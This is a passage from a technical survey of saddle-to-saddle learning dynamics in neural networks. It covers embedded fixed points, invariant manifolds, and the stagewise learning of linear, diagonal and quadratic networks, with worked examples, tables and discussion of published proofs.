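With a single input and no bias, H is one number, and if it is nonzero, splitting a unit at an imperfect local minimum always leaves local minima somewhere on the line. With more inputs, H has more eigenvalues, and if two of them have opposite signs, every point on the line is a saddle. Embedded fixed points are therefore mostly saddles only under certain conditions, and a wide network can have local minima that come from narrower ones.

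The target x₁² + x₂², which Zhang and colleagues used with units of the form v(u·x)², makes a convenient example. Suppose the two inputs are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance one. The best single unit then computes (4/3)x₁², or the same function along some other direction. Its error is e = x₁²/3 − x₂², so what is missing is the x₂² term. If two copies with γ = ½ move apart by δ along the x₂ axis, they compute

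(2/3)(x₁ + δx₂/2)² + (2/3)(x₁ − δx₂/2)² = (4/3)x₁² + (δ²/3)x₂².

The difference between the copies supplies some of the missing term, and the loss ½⟨e²⟩ falls by (8/9)δ². With γ = 2, the outgoing weights are 8/3 and −4/3. Pulling the copies apart in the same way then adds −(8/3)δ²x₂², which has the wrong sign, so the loss rises.

Several outputs make saddles more common. The copies can then also differ in how they divide their influence among the outputs. Let their outgoing weights be γ(a + (1 − γ)s) and (1 − γ)(a − γs), which still add up to a. The change in the loss becomes

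γ(1 − γ)[s·Fδ + ½δᵀHδ], where F = ⟨e (∇φ)ᵀ⟩

has one row per output. With a single output and a nonzero a, the fixed-point condition forces F to be zero. With more outputs it usually does not. If F is not zero, one can make the first term negative by choosing the sign of s, and larger than the second by making s long compared with δ. The loss then falls whichever sign γ(1 − γ) has. Fukumizu and colleagues accordingly prove that splitting gives a saddle for every γ other than 0 and 1 if H has eigenvalues of both signs, or if they all have the same sign and F is not zero.

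ReLU networks behave differently because the second derivative of ReLU is zero on either side of its kink. If no training input falls on the kink, H is zero, and pulling equal copies apart does not change the loss to second order. The copies can escape only through F, which requires at least two outputs. ReLU networks can also have "dead" units, which smooth networks lack. If a unit's bias is low enough, its output is zero on every training input and stays zero after any small change to its weights, so its gradient is zero. Fukumizu and colleagues show that adding dead units to a network at a local minimum always gives a local minimum of the wider network.

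An ordinary silent unit, with both weights at their special values, can be tested in the same way as a copy with no outgoing weight. Giving it small incoming weights u and a small outgoing weight v changes the loss by about v⟨e φ(x; u)⟩. If the average ⟨e φ(x; u)⟩ is nonzero for some arbitrarily small change in u, choosing the right sign for v lowers the loss, so the point is a saddle. In the example above, the average for a silent second unit is ⟨e(u·x)²⟩ = −(8/3)u₂², where u₂ is its weight on x₂, so the loss falls as soon as u₂ is nonzero and v is positive.

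Zhang and colleagues note that linear networks of any depth have the strongest guarantee. If the target is nonzero, every fixed point that comes from the best solution of a linear network that is too narrow is a saddle.

### How many there are and how they connect

A given narrow solution appears in a wide network many times over. Suppose the narrow network has r different units and the wide one has m. Each of the m units must be a copy of one of the r, and each of the r needs at least one copy. Şimşek and colleagues count the ways to do this:

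G(r, m) = Σᵢ (−1)^(r−i) C(r, i) iᵐ, with i from 1 to r,

where C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of r. Each way gives a separate flat set of fixed points of dimension m − r. A two-unit solution appears in a ten-unit network as 1,022 such sets, each with eight dimensions, and a three-unit solution as 55,980.

Brea and colleagues had counted some of these points earlier by studying paths between equivalent solutions. One can move between two solutions that differ only in the order of two units by bringing the units together until their weights are equal, exchanging their labels, and retracing the path. Brea and colleagues call the point where the weights become equal a permutation point. In a layer with n units, a solution with n − 1 different units gives n!(n − 1)/2 permutation points, or about 16.3 million for ten units.

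They followed such paths in networks with two hidden layers of 10, 15, 20 or 25 units each. The networks were first trained to classify MNIST digits, and a student was then trained to reproduce the ten outputs of a trained copy of itself. Starting from the exact solution, they reduced the distance between two similar units of the second hidden layer in 100 steps, adjusting all other parameters by gradient descent at each step. In most runs the loss rose all the way to the meeting point, which indicates a saddle there. In a few runs the path crossed a saddle earlier. The loss at the meeting point was lower in wider networks, and training accuracy fell only slightly.

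At a permutation point, units 1 and 2 have the same incoming weights, so one of them is redundant and the whole layer can be reordered without changing the loss. Once unit 2's outgoing weight is transferred to unit 1, unit 2 has no influence on the output, and its incoming weights can move freely until they match those of another unit, say unit 3. Unit 3's outgoing weight can then be transferred to unit 2, which takes over unit 3's role and leaves unit 3 free to move. Repeating these steps can put the units in any order.

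Şimşek and colleagues apply the same idea to the best solutions. If r* is the smallest number of units that can fit the data perfectly, and the solution with r* units is unique up to reordering, then a network of that width has r*! separate perfect solutions. Adding one unit connects all of them into one set, and in a deep network one extra unit per hidden layer is enough. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) treats splitting and merging as the continuous symmetries that a network gains once it is wider than its function requires.

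The fixed points with nonzero loss are not connected in this way. Şimşek and colleagues prove that the G(r, m) sets from one narrow solution never touch. A path between them can keep the loss constant, but it passes through states where a unit with zero outgoing weight has arbitrary incoming weights, and these are generally not fixed points. Gradient descent could leave the path there and reduce the loss. For a perfect solution, the error e is zero everywhere, so all gradients vanish and every point on the path is a fixed point.

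As a network gets wider, sets of perfect solutions can come to outnumber sets of fixed points from narrower networks. By the formulas of Şimşek and colleagues, if a target needs 30 units, a 31-unit network has about 6.6 times as many sets of fixed points from each 29-unit solution as sets of perfect solutions. With 300 units, all the sets from narrower networks together number less than 0.004% of the sets of perfect solutions, provided that the narrower networks do not have too many different fixed points. In their experiments with a four-unit teacher, only some of 50 random starts led to a perfect solution when the student had five units, but all did when it had 45.

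The experiment is consistent with the count but does not show that the count is the cause. All these sets occupy a negligible part of the space of all weights, and their number does not determine how many trajectories pass near them. Şimşek and colleagues found direct evidence that trained networks end up in states with redundant units. They trained 50 students with ten units each on data from a four-unit teacher, using an activation function that excludes additional symmetries, and all of them reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Each of the 500 hidden units was either a copy of a teacher unit or part of a group that contributed nothing to the output, such as a unit with zero outgoing weight or a pair of units with the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights.

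### States that gradient flow preserves

The argument uses invariant manifolds, which are sets of weight settings that gradient flow never leaves, to explain how the weights move between plateaus. Fixed points do not explain this movement.

The proof that equal units stay equal needs only the permutation symmetry. Let L(θᵢ, θⱼ) be the loss, leaving out the other weights. Exchanging the two units does not change the loss, so L(p, q) = L(q, p) for all p and q. Differentiating with respect to p shows that the gradient for unit i at (p, q) equals the gradient for unit j at (q, p). If p = q, the two units have the same gradient and therefore stay equal, as the two tanh units did in the earlier example.

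Şimşek and colleagues prove this for any model with interchangeable parts, including matrix factorization and mixtures of Gaussian distributions. They also prove that if all units start out different, no two become equal in finite time, as Maleknia and Sato noted for the two-unit network. Equal units stay equal when the flow is run backwards, so two units that are equal at any moment must have been equal from the start. Different units can still converge to each other as time goes to infinity.

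Zhang and colleagues list four preserved relationships, which correspond to the four constructions:

- Equal units, θᵢ = θⱼ, for any φ.
- A silent unit, with uᵢ = u₀ and vᵢ = 0, if φ(x; u₀) is zero for every input. Both of its gradients are zero, so it does not move.
- Proportional units, θᵢ = cθⱼ, if scaling u scales φ by the same factor (for ReLU, c must be positive). Multiplying all the weights of a unit by c multiplies both of its gradients by c, so the ratio does not change.
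- Linearly dependent units, θᵢ = Σⱼ cⱼθⱼ, if φ is linear in u. All units then obey the same linear equations, and a combination of solutions is again a solution.

The conditions for units to stay equal or proportional during training are stricter than those for a fixed point. Splitting a unit with shares of 0.3 and 0.7 gives a fixed point, but the copies have different outgoing weights, so they do not count as equal. If the rest of the network changes and the gradients of their incoming weights are no longer zero, those weights move at rates in the ratio 3 to 7, and the copies separate. Only an even split is both a fixed point and part of the manifold of equal units. Likewise, a proportional ReLU unit can have any α and β at a fixed point, but it stays proportional during training only if the same factor c applies to its incoming and outgoing weights.

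Each independent relationship reduces the effective width by one. For example, a ten-unit network with θ₁ = θ₂ and θ₃ = θ₄ can compute only what an eight-unit network can, and this remains true throughout gradient flow.

### From one saddle to the next

The fixed points and the manifolds together connect one saddle to the next. At an embedded fixed point with effective width h, the weights satisfy several relationships. A small, carefully chosen change breaks exactly one of them and puts the weights on a manifold with effective width h + 1. Gradient flow then stays on that manifold and, if it converges, ends at a fixed point whose function can be computed with h + 1 units. Zhang and colleagues identify each such transition with one cycle of saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

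In the example with the target x₁² + x₂², a network of ten silent units has zero output, zero effective width and a loss of 4. If unit 1 instead starts with a small weight on x₁ and a small positive outgoing weight, the other nine units stay silent and the network trains exactly as a one-unit network would. Unit 1 grows until it computes (4/3)x₁² and the loss is 4/3. This is a fixed point of the one-unit network and a saddle of the ten-unit network. If unit 2 then receives a small weight on x₂ and a small positive outgoing weight, the network trains as a two-unit network would and reaches x₁² + x₂², where the loss is zero.

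The change that breaks the relationship must lower the loss. If it does, the trajectory cannot return to the saddle, because gradient flow never raises the loss. Suppose instead that unit 2 starts with a weight of ε on x₂ and an outgoing weight of −ε. The unit then contributes a small negative multiple of x₂², and gradient flow shrinks this contribution. For units of this form, 2v² − |u|² stays constant under gradient flow, where |u| is the length of the incoming weights. The incoming weights therefore fall to zero while the outgoing weight stops at −ε/√2. The effective width is one again, and the loss stays at 4/3.

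Nothing so far shows that ordinary training follows these routes. Random starting weights satisfy none of the relationships, and the manifolds need not attract nearby weights. Saad and Solla's units, for example, separated exponentially. Whether the weights stay close to a manifold with one more effective unit depends on the fourth premise, uneven growth.

### Are the lists complete?

Zhang and colleagues have found no fixed points or invariant manifolds beyond those they list, but they do not know whether others exist. If the list of fixed points were complete under reasonable assumptions, then at every plateau the network would be computing a function that a narrower network could compute.

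Taken literally, the lists leave out a few simple cases. The stopped unit in the last example has zero incoming weights and a nonzero outgoing weight. For units of the form v(u·x)², this is a fixed point for any dataset, but the unit is not silent as defined above. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), two tanh units with θᵢ = −θⱼ contribute the same function, and gradient flow preserves this relationship as it preserves equality. Zhang and colleagues also ask whether particular datasets could create additional fixed points. The dead ReLU units described by Fukumizu and colleagues are one example, since whether a unit is dead depends on the training inputs.

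In all three cases a narrower network could produce the same outputs on the training data, so a plateau there would still mean what Zhang and colleagues hope. The harder case is a saddle where every unit contributes something that no narrower network can reproduce. Şimşek and colleagues leave open whether networks with more units than necessary have fixed points that do not come from narrower networks.

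## Linear networks: some directions are learned before others

In linear networks, the data make some weights grow much faster than others, and this brings random starting weights close to an invariant manifold. A linear network has no activation function, so each unit computes φ(x; u) = u·x and the whole network multiplies its input by a matrix:

f(x) = Wx, with W = Σᵢ vᵢuᵢᵀ.

The effective width is therefore the rank of W, which is the smallest number of terms of the form vuᵀ that sum to W. A linear network can compute only the functions that a single matrix can, but it learns them differently.

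Suppose that the inputs are whitened, which means that their components are uncorrelated and have an average square of one. Up to a constant, the squared loss is then half the squared distance between W and the input-output correlation matrix C = ⟨y xᵀ⟩, the average over the training data of target times input. If one trained the entries of W directly, gradient flow would give dW/dt = C − W. Every entry would approach its final value exponentially and at the same rate, without a plateau. In the network, gradient flow acts on the two factors instead:

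dvᵢ/dt = (C − W)uᵢ

duᵢ/dt = (C − W)ᵀvᵢ.

The outgoing weights change at a speed proportional to the incoming weights, and vice versa. If both start small, they change slowly at first and then speed each other up, so learning is nonlinear in time even though the output is linear in the input.

### The exact solution for one direction

Any matrix C has a singular value decomposition C = Σₖ sₖqₖrₖᵀ. The input patterns rₖ are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the output patterns qₖ. The singular values sₖ are positive or zero and are ordered from largest to smallest. Each term is one direction of the target and maps the input pattern rₖ to the output pattern qₖ with strength sₖ. For example, if the target is y₁ = 2x₁ and y₂ = x₂, the singular values are 2 and 1. The first direction links x₁ to y₁ and the second links x₂ to y₂.

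Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations for starting weights that are already aligned with these directions. Each direction has its own pattern of activity across the hidden units, and the patterns of different directions are perpendicular, so the directions never interfere with each other. The simplest case is one unit per direction, with u = b·r and v = b·q. The strength a = b² with which the network carries out the direction then follows the equation from the earlier one-unit example, with s in place of 1:

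da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Starting from a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1) exp(−2st)).

This is an S-shaped curve that reaches half its final height at t = ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s). Apart from the logarithm, this time is inversely proportional to the singular value s, so the network learns directions with large singular values before those with small ones.

The table applies the formula to the target with singular values 2 and 1.

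| Starting strength a₀ | Half-height, s = 2 | Half-height, s = 1 | Time from 90% of the first direction to 10% of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.9 | 3.5 | −0.1 (they overlap) |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.6 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| 10⁻¹² | 7.1 | 13.8 | 5.1 |

The loss starts at 2.5, falls to 0.5 as the network learns the first direction, and falls to zero as it learns the second. With a₀ = 10⁻³, the second direction begins to rise just before the first has finished, so the loss curve bends between the two drops but hardly flattens. Smaller values of a₀ lengthen the initial plateau and create a second one between the drops. The first direction takes 1.1 units of time to rise from 10% to 90%, and the second takes 2.2, whatever a₀ is. Since a₀ is a product of incoming and outgoing weights, weights of about 10⁻³ correspond to a₀ of about 10⁻⁶.

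Aligned starting weights are artificial because setting them requires knowing the singular vectors of the data. Saxe and colleagues therefore compared their formula with simulations from small random weights. The training set had 32 perpendicular input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features generated from a five-level binary tree, so that items on nearby branches shared many features. The network had 32 hidden units and a₀ was 10⁻⁶. The S-shaped curves were a reasonable approximation for both the linear network and a network with tanh units, although Saxe and colleagues warned that the agreement with tanh probably depends on the task.

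The comparison also measured how far the simulations lagged behind the formula. With random weights, the activity patterns of different directions overlap across the hidden units, and terms in the full equations push them apart. Saxe and colleagues attribute the delay in the linear network to this competition.

### All units turn the same way

Zhang and colleagues analysed what happens to random weights before the loss begins to fall. If the weights have size ε, then W has size ε², which is negligible next to C. The equations become

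dvᵢ/dt = Cuᵢ and duᵢ/dt = Cᵀvᵢ,

in which no unit affects any other. For each direction k, the sum qₖ·vᵢ + rₖ·uᵢ grows as exp(sₖt) and the difference qₖ·vᵢ − rₖ·uᵢ shrinks as exp(−sₖt). Every unit therefore has a part that grows along the first direction at rate s₁, a part that grows along the second at the slower rate s₂, and so on.

The part along the first direction grows from ε to a size of order one in a time ln(1/ε)/s₁. In that time the part along the second direction grows only to

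ε · exp(s₂ ln(1/ε)/s₁) = ε^(1−s₂/s₁).

For independent Gaussian starting weights, Zhang and colleagues prove that when the first direction reaches order one, everything outside it is at most of this order. With ε = 10⁻³ and s₂/s₁ = 0.5, the remainder is about 0.03, so the weights lie almost entirely along one direction. With s₂/s₁ = 0.9, it is about 0.5, so the directions are barely separated. Reducing it to 0.03 at this ratio would require much smaller starting weights, with ε = 10⁻¹⁵.

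The theorem applies to the simplified equations, which stop being accurate just as the first direction reaches order one. It describes how the network leaves the saddle at zero but does not by itself prove that the network arrives at the next saddle.

At this point the weights of unit i are approximately vᵢ = cᵢq₁ and uᵢ = cᵢr₁, where cᵢ depends on the unit's random initial weights, so the units' weights are approximately proportional to one another. Gradient flow in a linear network preserves exact proportionality, so the weights are near an invariant manifold of effective width one. The network computes approximately (Σᵢcᵢ²) q₁(r₁·x), which a single unit could also compute. All the hidden units can still be active, whereas in the ten-unit network with squared activations, one unit had large weights and the other nine had weights close to zero.

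The strength Σᵢcᵢ² then rises along the S-shaped curve until it reaches s₁. A network with one output has only this stage, because a matrix with one row has rank at most one. Its loss starts on a plateau and drops once. If several directions share the largest singular value, the units grow along all of them at the same rate, and the effective width jumps from zero to the number of such directions.

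### How the step repeats

When the network has learned the first direction, C − W is C without its first term, and its largest singular value is s₂. The weights along all other directions are still small, so their equations are again approximately linear, with C − W in place of C. The second direction now grows fastest, and the effective width rises to two. The network keeps adding directions until it has learned all of them or has no hidden units left. If it runs out of units first, it ends with the strongest directions that fit, which Saxe and colleagues describe as the closest approximation to C of that rank.

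The second direction does not start again from ε, because it has been growing since the beginning. It leaves the first stage at size ε^(1−s₂/s₁) and reaches order one after a further

(1/s₂ − 1/s₁) ln(1/ε).

For singular values 2 and 1 and ε = 10⁻³, this gives about 3.5, close to the interval of 3.3 between the half-heights in the exact solution with a₀ = 10⁻⁶. The plateau between two drops is therefore long if the second singular value is small, and it disappears if the two singular values are equal.

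This description is simplest for whitened inputs. With correlated inputs, the weights still leave zero along the singular vectors of C, but at each saddle the network has learned the best fit along some of the eigenvectors of C⟨xxᵀ⟩⁻¹Cᵀ and nothing along the rest. This matrix measures how much of each output pattern is predictable from the input, and its eigenvectors generally differ from the singular vectors of C. The network may therefore start learning along one direction and settle on another. A target with ten directions has 120 different fixed points of effective width three, one for each choice of three directions. Zhang and colleagues consider it an open problem which one the network approaches at each stage.

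### Pairs of handwritten digits

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on data that violate its assumptions by training networks to tell two MNIST digits apart. Each image has 784 pixels, and the target was (1, 0) for one digit and (0, 1) for the other. Neighbouring pixels are correlated, so the inputs are not white. They trained the networks with a learning rate of 0.01 on random batches of 64 images, which made the gradient noisy.

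Since the target has two components, W has rank at most two, so a linear network can have at most two steps, and both appeared. Zhang and colleagues also tracked the three largest singular values of the 1,000 × 784 matrix of incoming weights. The largest grew during the first drop in the loss and the second largest during the second drop. The third stayed close to zero, so the matrix had approximately rank two at the end, even though the network had 1,000 hidden units.

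For the linear network, the theory relates the length of each plateau to a singular value. The relevant value for the first plateau is the largest singular value of C. For the second, it is the largest singular value of what remains of C after removing the output pattern learned by the best rank-one fit.

| Digit pair | Singular value for the first plateau | Singular value for the second plateau |
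|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 4.20 | 3.90 |
| 0 and 8 | 5.21 | 5.21 |
| 5 and 7 | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| 3 and 5 | 4.62 | 1.38 |

Zhang and colleagues report that these values approximately match the plateau lengths. The values for the first plateau are all similar. For the second plateau, the pair 3 and 5 has by far the smallest value, which fits its long plateau. This agreement is the main support for the theory on real data, but it is based on four pairs and a visual comparison of noisy curves.

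The entry for 0 and 8 is odd. The two values can be equal only if the best rank-one fit leaves the strongest output pattern of C unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with weights that first grow along that pattern. Either the number is a misprint or the first saddle for this pair is not the one the simple account predicts.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with ReLU units. The loss followed the same pattern, and the singular values of the incoming weights again grew when it dropped. The alignment theorem does not cover these runs. The small third singular value is more informative here than in the linear network, because a ReLU network with two outputs could use more than two directions.

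### What the proofs cover

The evidence so far is an exact solution for aligned weights, simulations, and a theorem about the first escape from a saddle. A complete proof would follow gradient flow from random starting weights through every saddle. Existing proofs come closer to this for some starting weights and data than for others.

Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, proved the first step for ordinary random weights. They drew Gaussian weights, multiplied them by a factor α, and let α shrink to zero while the width stayed fixed. The inputs do not have to be white and the loss can be any convex function of W, provided that its gradient at W = 0 has a single largest singular value. The trajectory then leaves zero after a time of order ln(1/α) and follows the path of a network with one hidden unit to a saddle of rank one. (This is the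 case of one hidden layer. They also treat deeper networks, with longer escape times.)

The limiting path is unique only up to a rotation of the hidden layer. Rotating the incoming and outgoing weights together mixes the hidden units but leaves a linear network's output unchanged. Relabelling the units is a special case of this, so linear networks have a much larger symmetry than permutation symmetry. This is why the single effective unit can appear in any mixture of the hidden units.

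Jacot and colleagues state the rest of the sequence as a conjecture. In one simulation, a four-layer network trained to recover a rank-three matrix showed three plateaus, as the conjecture predicts. Their proof stops at the second saddle because it requires the weights to have some component along the direction of fastest escape. At the first saddle, the origin, Gaussian starting weights have such a component with probability one. Near the next saddle, the position of the weights results from earlier training, and the proof does not rule out that the trajectory arrives along a "bad" direction from which it escapes more slowly or not at all. Jacot and colleagues note that adding a little random noise near each saddle could remove this difficulty. They also note that a 2020 analysis by Li and colleagues likewise proves only the first step.

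#### Diagonal networks

Complete proofs exist for a simpler model, the diagonal linear network, in which each input has its own weights and the coefficient of input i is a product of them, such as uᵢvᵢ or uᵢ²/4. Berthier (2022), in *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks*, used uᵢ²/4. If aᵢ is this coefficient, pᵢ is the correlation of input i with the target and Mᵢⱼ is the correlation between inputs i and j, gradient flow gives

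daᵢ/dt = aᵢ(pᵢ − Σⱼ Mᵢⱼaⱼ).

A coefficient that is exactly zero stays zero, so every subset of the inputs has a fixed point, where the coefficients of those inputs give the best fit possible with them alone and all other coefficients are zero. The same equations describe interacting animal populations, with aᵢ as the size of population i.

An example with two inputs shows how the stages interact. Let p₁ = 2, p₂ = 1, M₁₁ = M₂₂ = 1 and M₁₂ = −½, and let both coefficients start at ε. The first coefficient, a₁, grows at rate 2, becomes large at time ½ ln(1/ε), and settles at 2. By then a₂ has reached only √ε. Its growth rate then rises from 1 to 1 + ½·2 = 2, so it becomes large at time ¾ ln(1/ε). Without the correlation, it would become large at ln(1/ε). The coefficients then settle at a₁ = 10/3 and a₂ = 8/3. The second drop in the loss is larger than the first, 8/3 compared with 2.

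Berthier proves that, as ε goes to zero, the network spends almost all its time at such fixed points and switches between them abruptly. If all coefficients start at ε, the inputs in use at time s·ln(1/ε) are those with nonzero coefficients at the minimum of the loss plus a penalty of (1/s)Σaᵢ. The penalty weakens with time, so more inputs become active. The proof assumes that every input correlates positively with the target and that no two inputs correlate positively with each other, which requires at least as many examples as inputs. In a simulation with four inputs and five examples, the last input to become active reduced the loss the most.

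*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) removes these restrictions and needs almost no assumptions about the data. The network jumps from saddle to saddle until it reaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. Pesme and Flammarion give an explicit recursive algorithm that computes the saddles and the jump times. Their result includes cases where some jumps do not increase the number of active inputs, so a drop in the loss need not add an effective unit, even when the complete sequence is known.

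Other work extends the argument beyond plain regression. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023) proves, under several assumptions, that a broader class of models with diagonal weights learns in stages and adds at most one active coordinate per stage. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) explains why neurons are selected one at a time. While all the weights are tiny, the network's errors barely change, so each neuron grows independently at its own constant rate until the fastest one grows away from zero.

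The proofs for diagonal networks do not depend on permutation symmetry. Each unit receives a different input, so exchanging two units generally changes the function, and the saddles exist because a unit with zero weights receives no gradient. The proofs therefore show that growth at different speeds can take a network through every saddle in turn, but they do not address the role of interchangeable units in the explanation.

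#### Silent alignment

The most complete result for linear networks with interchangeable units is in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, published in October 2026. "Silent alignment", a term from a 2022 paper by Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, means that the weights turn towards the right directions before the loss has moved. The newer paper describes this exactly for whitened inputs and a particular random start, in which all outgoing weights are zero and the incoming weights form a random matrix with perpendicular columns of equal length, scaled by √(2ρ). The layer can have no more units than there are inputs.

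In the limit of small ρ, training has two phases. In the first, which lasts for a time that does not depend on ρ, the singular vectors of W align with those of C, while W stays close to zero and the loss stays at its initial value. The squared error in the leading k directions shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2(sₖ − sₖ₊₁)t), up to a constant factor. For singular values 2 and 1, this is exp(−2t) for the first direction. If ρ is 10⁻⁶, the first direction reaches half its final strength at about t = 3.6, when exp(−2t) is already below one thousandth.

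In the second phase, the directions stay fixed and their strengths grow. At time t, the network has learned the directions whose singular value exceeds ln(1/ρ)/(2t) and almost nothing of the others, until it has learned as many directions as it has hidden units. For small ρ, the formula of Saxe and colleagues predicts the same timing when a₀ is of order ρ, although the starting weights here were not aligned with the data. Between learning one direction and the next, the network is near a saddle and computes the best fit whose rank is the number of directions learned so far.

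The theorem covers every saddle in the sequence, whereas Jacot and colleagues could prove only the first step. It also appears to go beyond the proofs surveyed by Zhang and colleagues, who counted diagonal networks as the only case with a proof for the full trajectory. The advance is smaller than this comparison suggests, because the paper credits earlier work with describing the same mechanism in two-layer linear networks. That work includes a 2023 result by Varre and colleagues for a similar initialization and layers at least as wide as the input. In their setting the singular vectors do not move, so there is no alignment phase.

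The proof also relies on a closed-form solution that exists because the inputs are white and the incoming and outgoing weights start with a very regular imbalance. Independent Gaussian weights in both layers, the initialization Jacot and colleagues used, do not have this regularity. According to the paper, the alignment phase should survive correlated inputs, because the correlations have almost no effect while the weights are tiny. But the singular values of C no longer fix the order in which the network then learns the directions, so that order may depend on the path the network takes.

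## Quadratic networks and attention heads: some units are learned before others

In a linear network, the data turn all units in the same direction, so the whole layer acts as one effective unit. Networks whose units are quadratic in their incoming weights also learn in stages, but there a single unit outgrows the rest because a unit's growth rate rises with its size. The random starting weights largely determine which unit this is.

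### Growth that depends on size

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect with the equation dv/dt = v². Its solution is

v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t),

which becomes infinite at the finite time t = 1/v₀. The table follows three units that start at slightly different sizes. The last column shows ordinary exponential growth, dv/dt = v, at the moment when the largest unit reaches 1.

| Start | t = 50 | t = 90 | t = 99 | Exponential growth |
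|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.047 | 0.08 | 0.9 |
| 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

Under exponential growth, the ratios between the units stay constant. Under dv/dt = v², an initial lead of about 10% becomes a factor of 12, and the unit that started at half the size of the largest has barely grown. Smaller initial values widen the gap. If the first two units start at 0.001 and 0.0009, the second is only at about 0.009 when the first reaches 1.

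In a network, the growth does not continue to infinity, because the error shrinks as the unit starts to fit the target. The equation describes only the growth before the error starts to shrink.

### From one equation to a network

Zhang and colleagues consider networks with one output of the form

f(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ uᵢᵀZ(x)uᵢ,

where Z(x) is a matrix that depends on the input. With Z(x) = xxᵀ, each unit contributes v(u·x)², as in the ten-unit example above. While the weights are small, the output is negligible next to the target y, and gradient flow on the squared loss becomes

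dvᵢ/dt = uᵢᵀCuᵢ and duᵢ/dt = 2vᵢCuᵢ, where C = ⟨y Z(x)⟩.

The matrix C plays the same role here as the input-output correlation matrix in a linear network. Each right-hand side contains a product of two weights of the same unit, so weights of size ε grow at a speed of order ε², compared with order ε in a linear network.

Zhang and colleagues state their proposition for these simplified equations. They assume that C is symmetric with both positive and negative eigenvalues, and that the starting weights are independent Gaussian numbers of small size ε. Then, with probability one, when the weights of one unit reach order one, those of all other units are still of order ε.

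The first part of the derivation is exact. Let s₁, s₂, … be the eigenvalues of C, and let aₖ be the component of u along the k-th eigenvector, divided by √2. After a change of time unit, each unit obeys

dv/dt = Σₖ sₖaₖ² and daₖ/dt = sₖvaₖ.

The quantity v² − Σₖaₖ² stays constant, and any two components of the same unit satisfy

aₖ(t)/aₖ(0) = (aₘ(t)/aₘ(0))^(sₖ/sₘ).

One component therefore determines all the others, so we can describe the whole unit with a single equation and integrate it. A unit with positive v grows fastest along the eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue, and a unit with negative v along the one with the most negative eigenvalue. The assumption about signs ensures that both kinds of unit can grow. Like the solution of dv/dt = v², the growing component reaches infinity in a finite time of order 1/ε.

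The second part estimates orders of magnitude. The gaps between the times at which different units take off are also of order 1/ε. From this, Zhang and colleagues infer that when the fastest unit arrives, a slower one has grown only by a factor that does not depend on ε. They present this as a derivation, whereas they give a proof for linear networks.

A scaling argument supports the estimate. Because the equations are purely quadratic, dividing all starting weights by ten keeps the shape of every trajectory but makes the weights ten times smaller and their evolution ten times slower. With starting weights of order one, the units take off at different times, and the slower units still have some finite size when the first takes off. Multiplying the starting weights by ε multiplies that size by ε. The unscaled size can be large, however, if two units take off at nearly the same time, which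 is more likely in a layer with many units.

The assumption about signs is not essential. For the target x₁² + x₂² with independent Gaussian inputs, C is four times the identity matrix, so it has no negative eigenvalue. In this case, some units that start with negative v stop growing, as one did in the earlier example with an outgoing weight of −ε. Others pass through v = 0 and then grow. In the experiment, one unit still grew far ahead of the other nine.

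Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the separation is at least as strong when the units are cubic in their incoming weights, because growth then resembles dv/dt = v³. Under that equation, when a unit that started at 0.010 reaches 1, one that started at 0.009 has reached only 0.02, compared with 0.08 in the quadratic case. They trained a network of ten cubic units on data generated by two such units. One of the ten was large on the middle plateau, and two were large at the end.

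### One active unit and many silent ones

If all quadratic units but one had weights of exactly zero, the network would stay on an invariant manifold of effective width one. After the first unit grows, the others still have weights of order ε, and each contributes only about ε³ to the output. These small units need a time of order 1/ε to grow, while the drop in the loss takes a time that does not depend on ε, so they hardly change during the drop. The network therefore approaches the best fit that one unit can achieve.

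In the earlier example with the target x₁² + x₂², suppose unit 1 starts with v = 0.005 and a weight of √2 · 0.005 on x₁, and unit 2 starts with v = 0.003 and a weight of √2 · 0.003 on x₂. In both units, v then follows dv/dt = 8v². Unit 1 grows sharply at about t = 25 and settles at (4/3)x₁². At t = 25, v in unit 2 has reached only about 0.0075.

On the plateau that follows, the correlation of Z(x) with the remaining error replaces C. Its entry is 8/3 for x₂² and zero for x₁², because the first unit already fits x₁² as well as one unit can. Unit 2 follows dv/dt = (16/3)v² and starts growing rapidly after another 25 units of time, at about t = 50. Halving all the starting weights would roughly double both waiting times. In a linear network, halving the weights would only add a constant to the first waiting time, because the escape time there grows as ln(1/ε).

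The proposition describes only the escape from zero. Zhang and colleagues argue that the same process repeats at later saddles among the remaining small units, but they do not prove that the trajectory reaches each saddle in turn.

### Sparse weights and low-rank weights

According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work had not distinguished the two mechanisms. They leave different patterns in the weights:

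| | Linear units | Quadratic units |
|---|---|---|
| What grows at different speeds | directions, across all units together | whole units |
| Cause of the difference | unequal singular values in the data | unequal starting weights |
| Size of the rest when the leading part reaches order one | ε^(1−s₂/s₁) | ε |
| Time to leave the saddle at zero | proportional to ln(1/ε) | proportional to 1/ε |
| Incoming weights on a plateau | low rank: many units share a few directions | sparse: a few units are large, the rest near zero |

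With ε = 0.005 and a second singular value half as large as the first, the remainder in a linear network is about 0.07, or 14 times ε. A sparse weight matrix has low rank, since a matrix with one nonzero row has rank one, but a low-rank matrix need not be sparse. Deleting half of the units in a linear network with effective width one would generally change the output, whereas in a quadratic network one could delete every small unit with almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues link low rank to features spread over many units, and sparsity to features in single units, which makes the network easier to prune.

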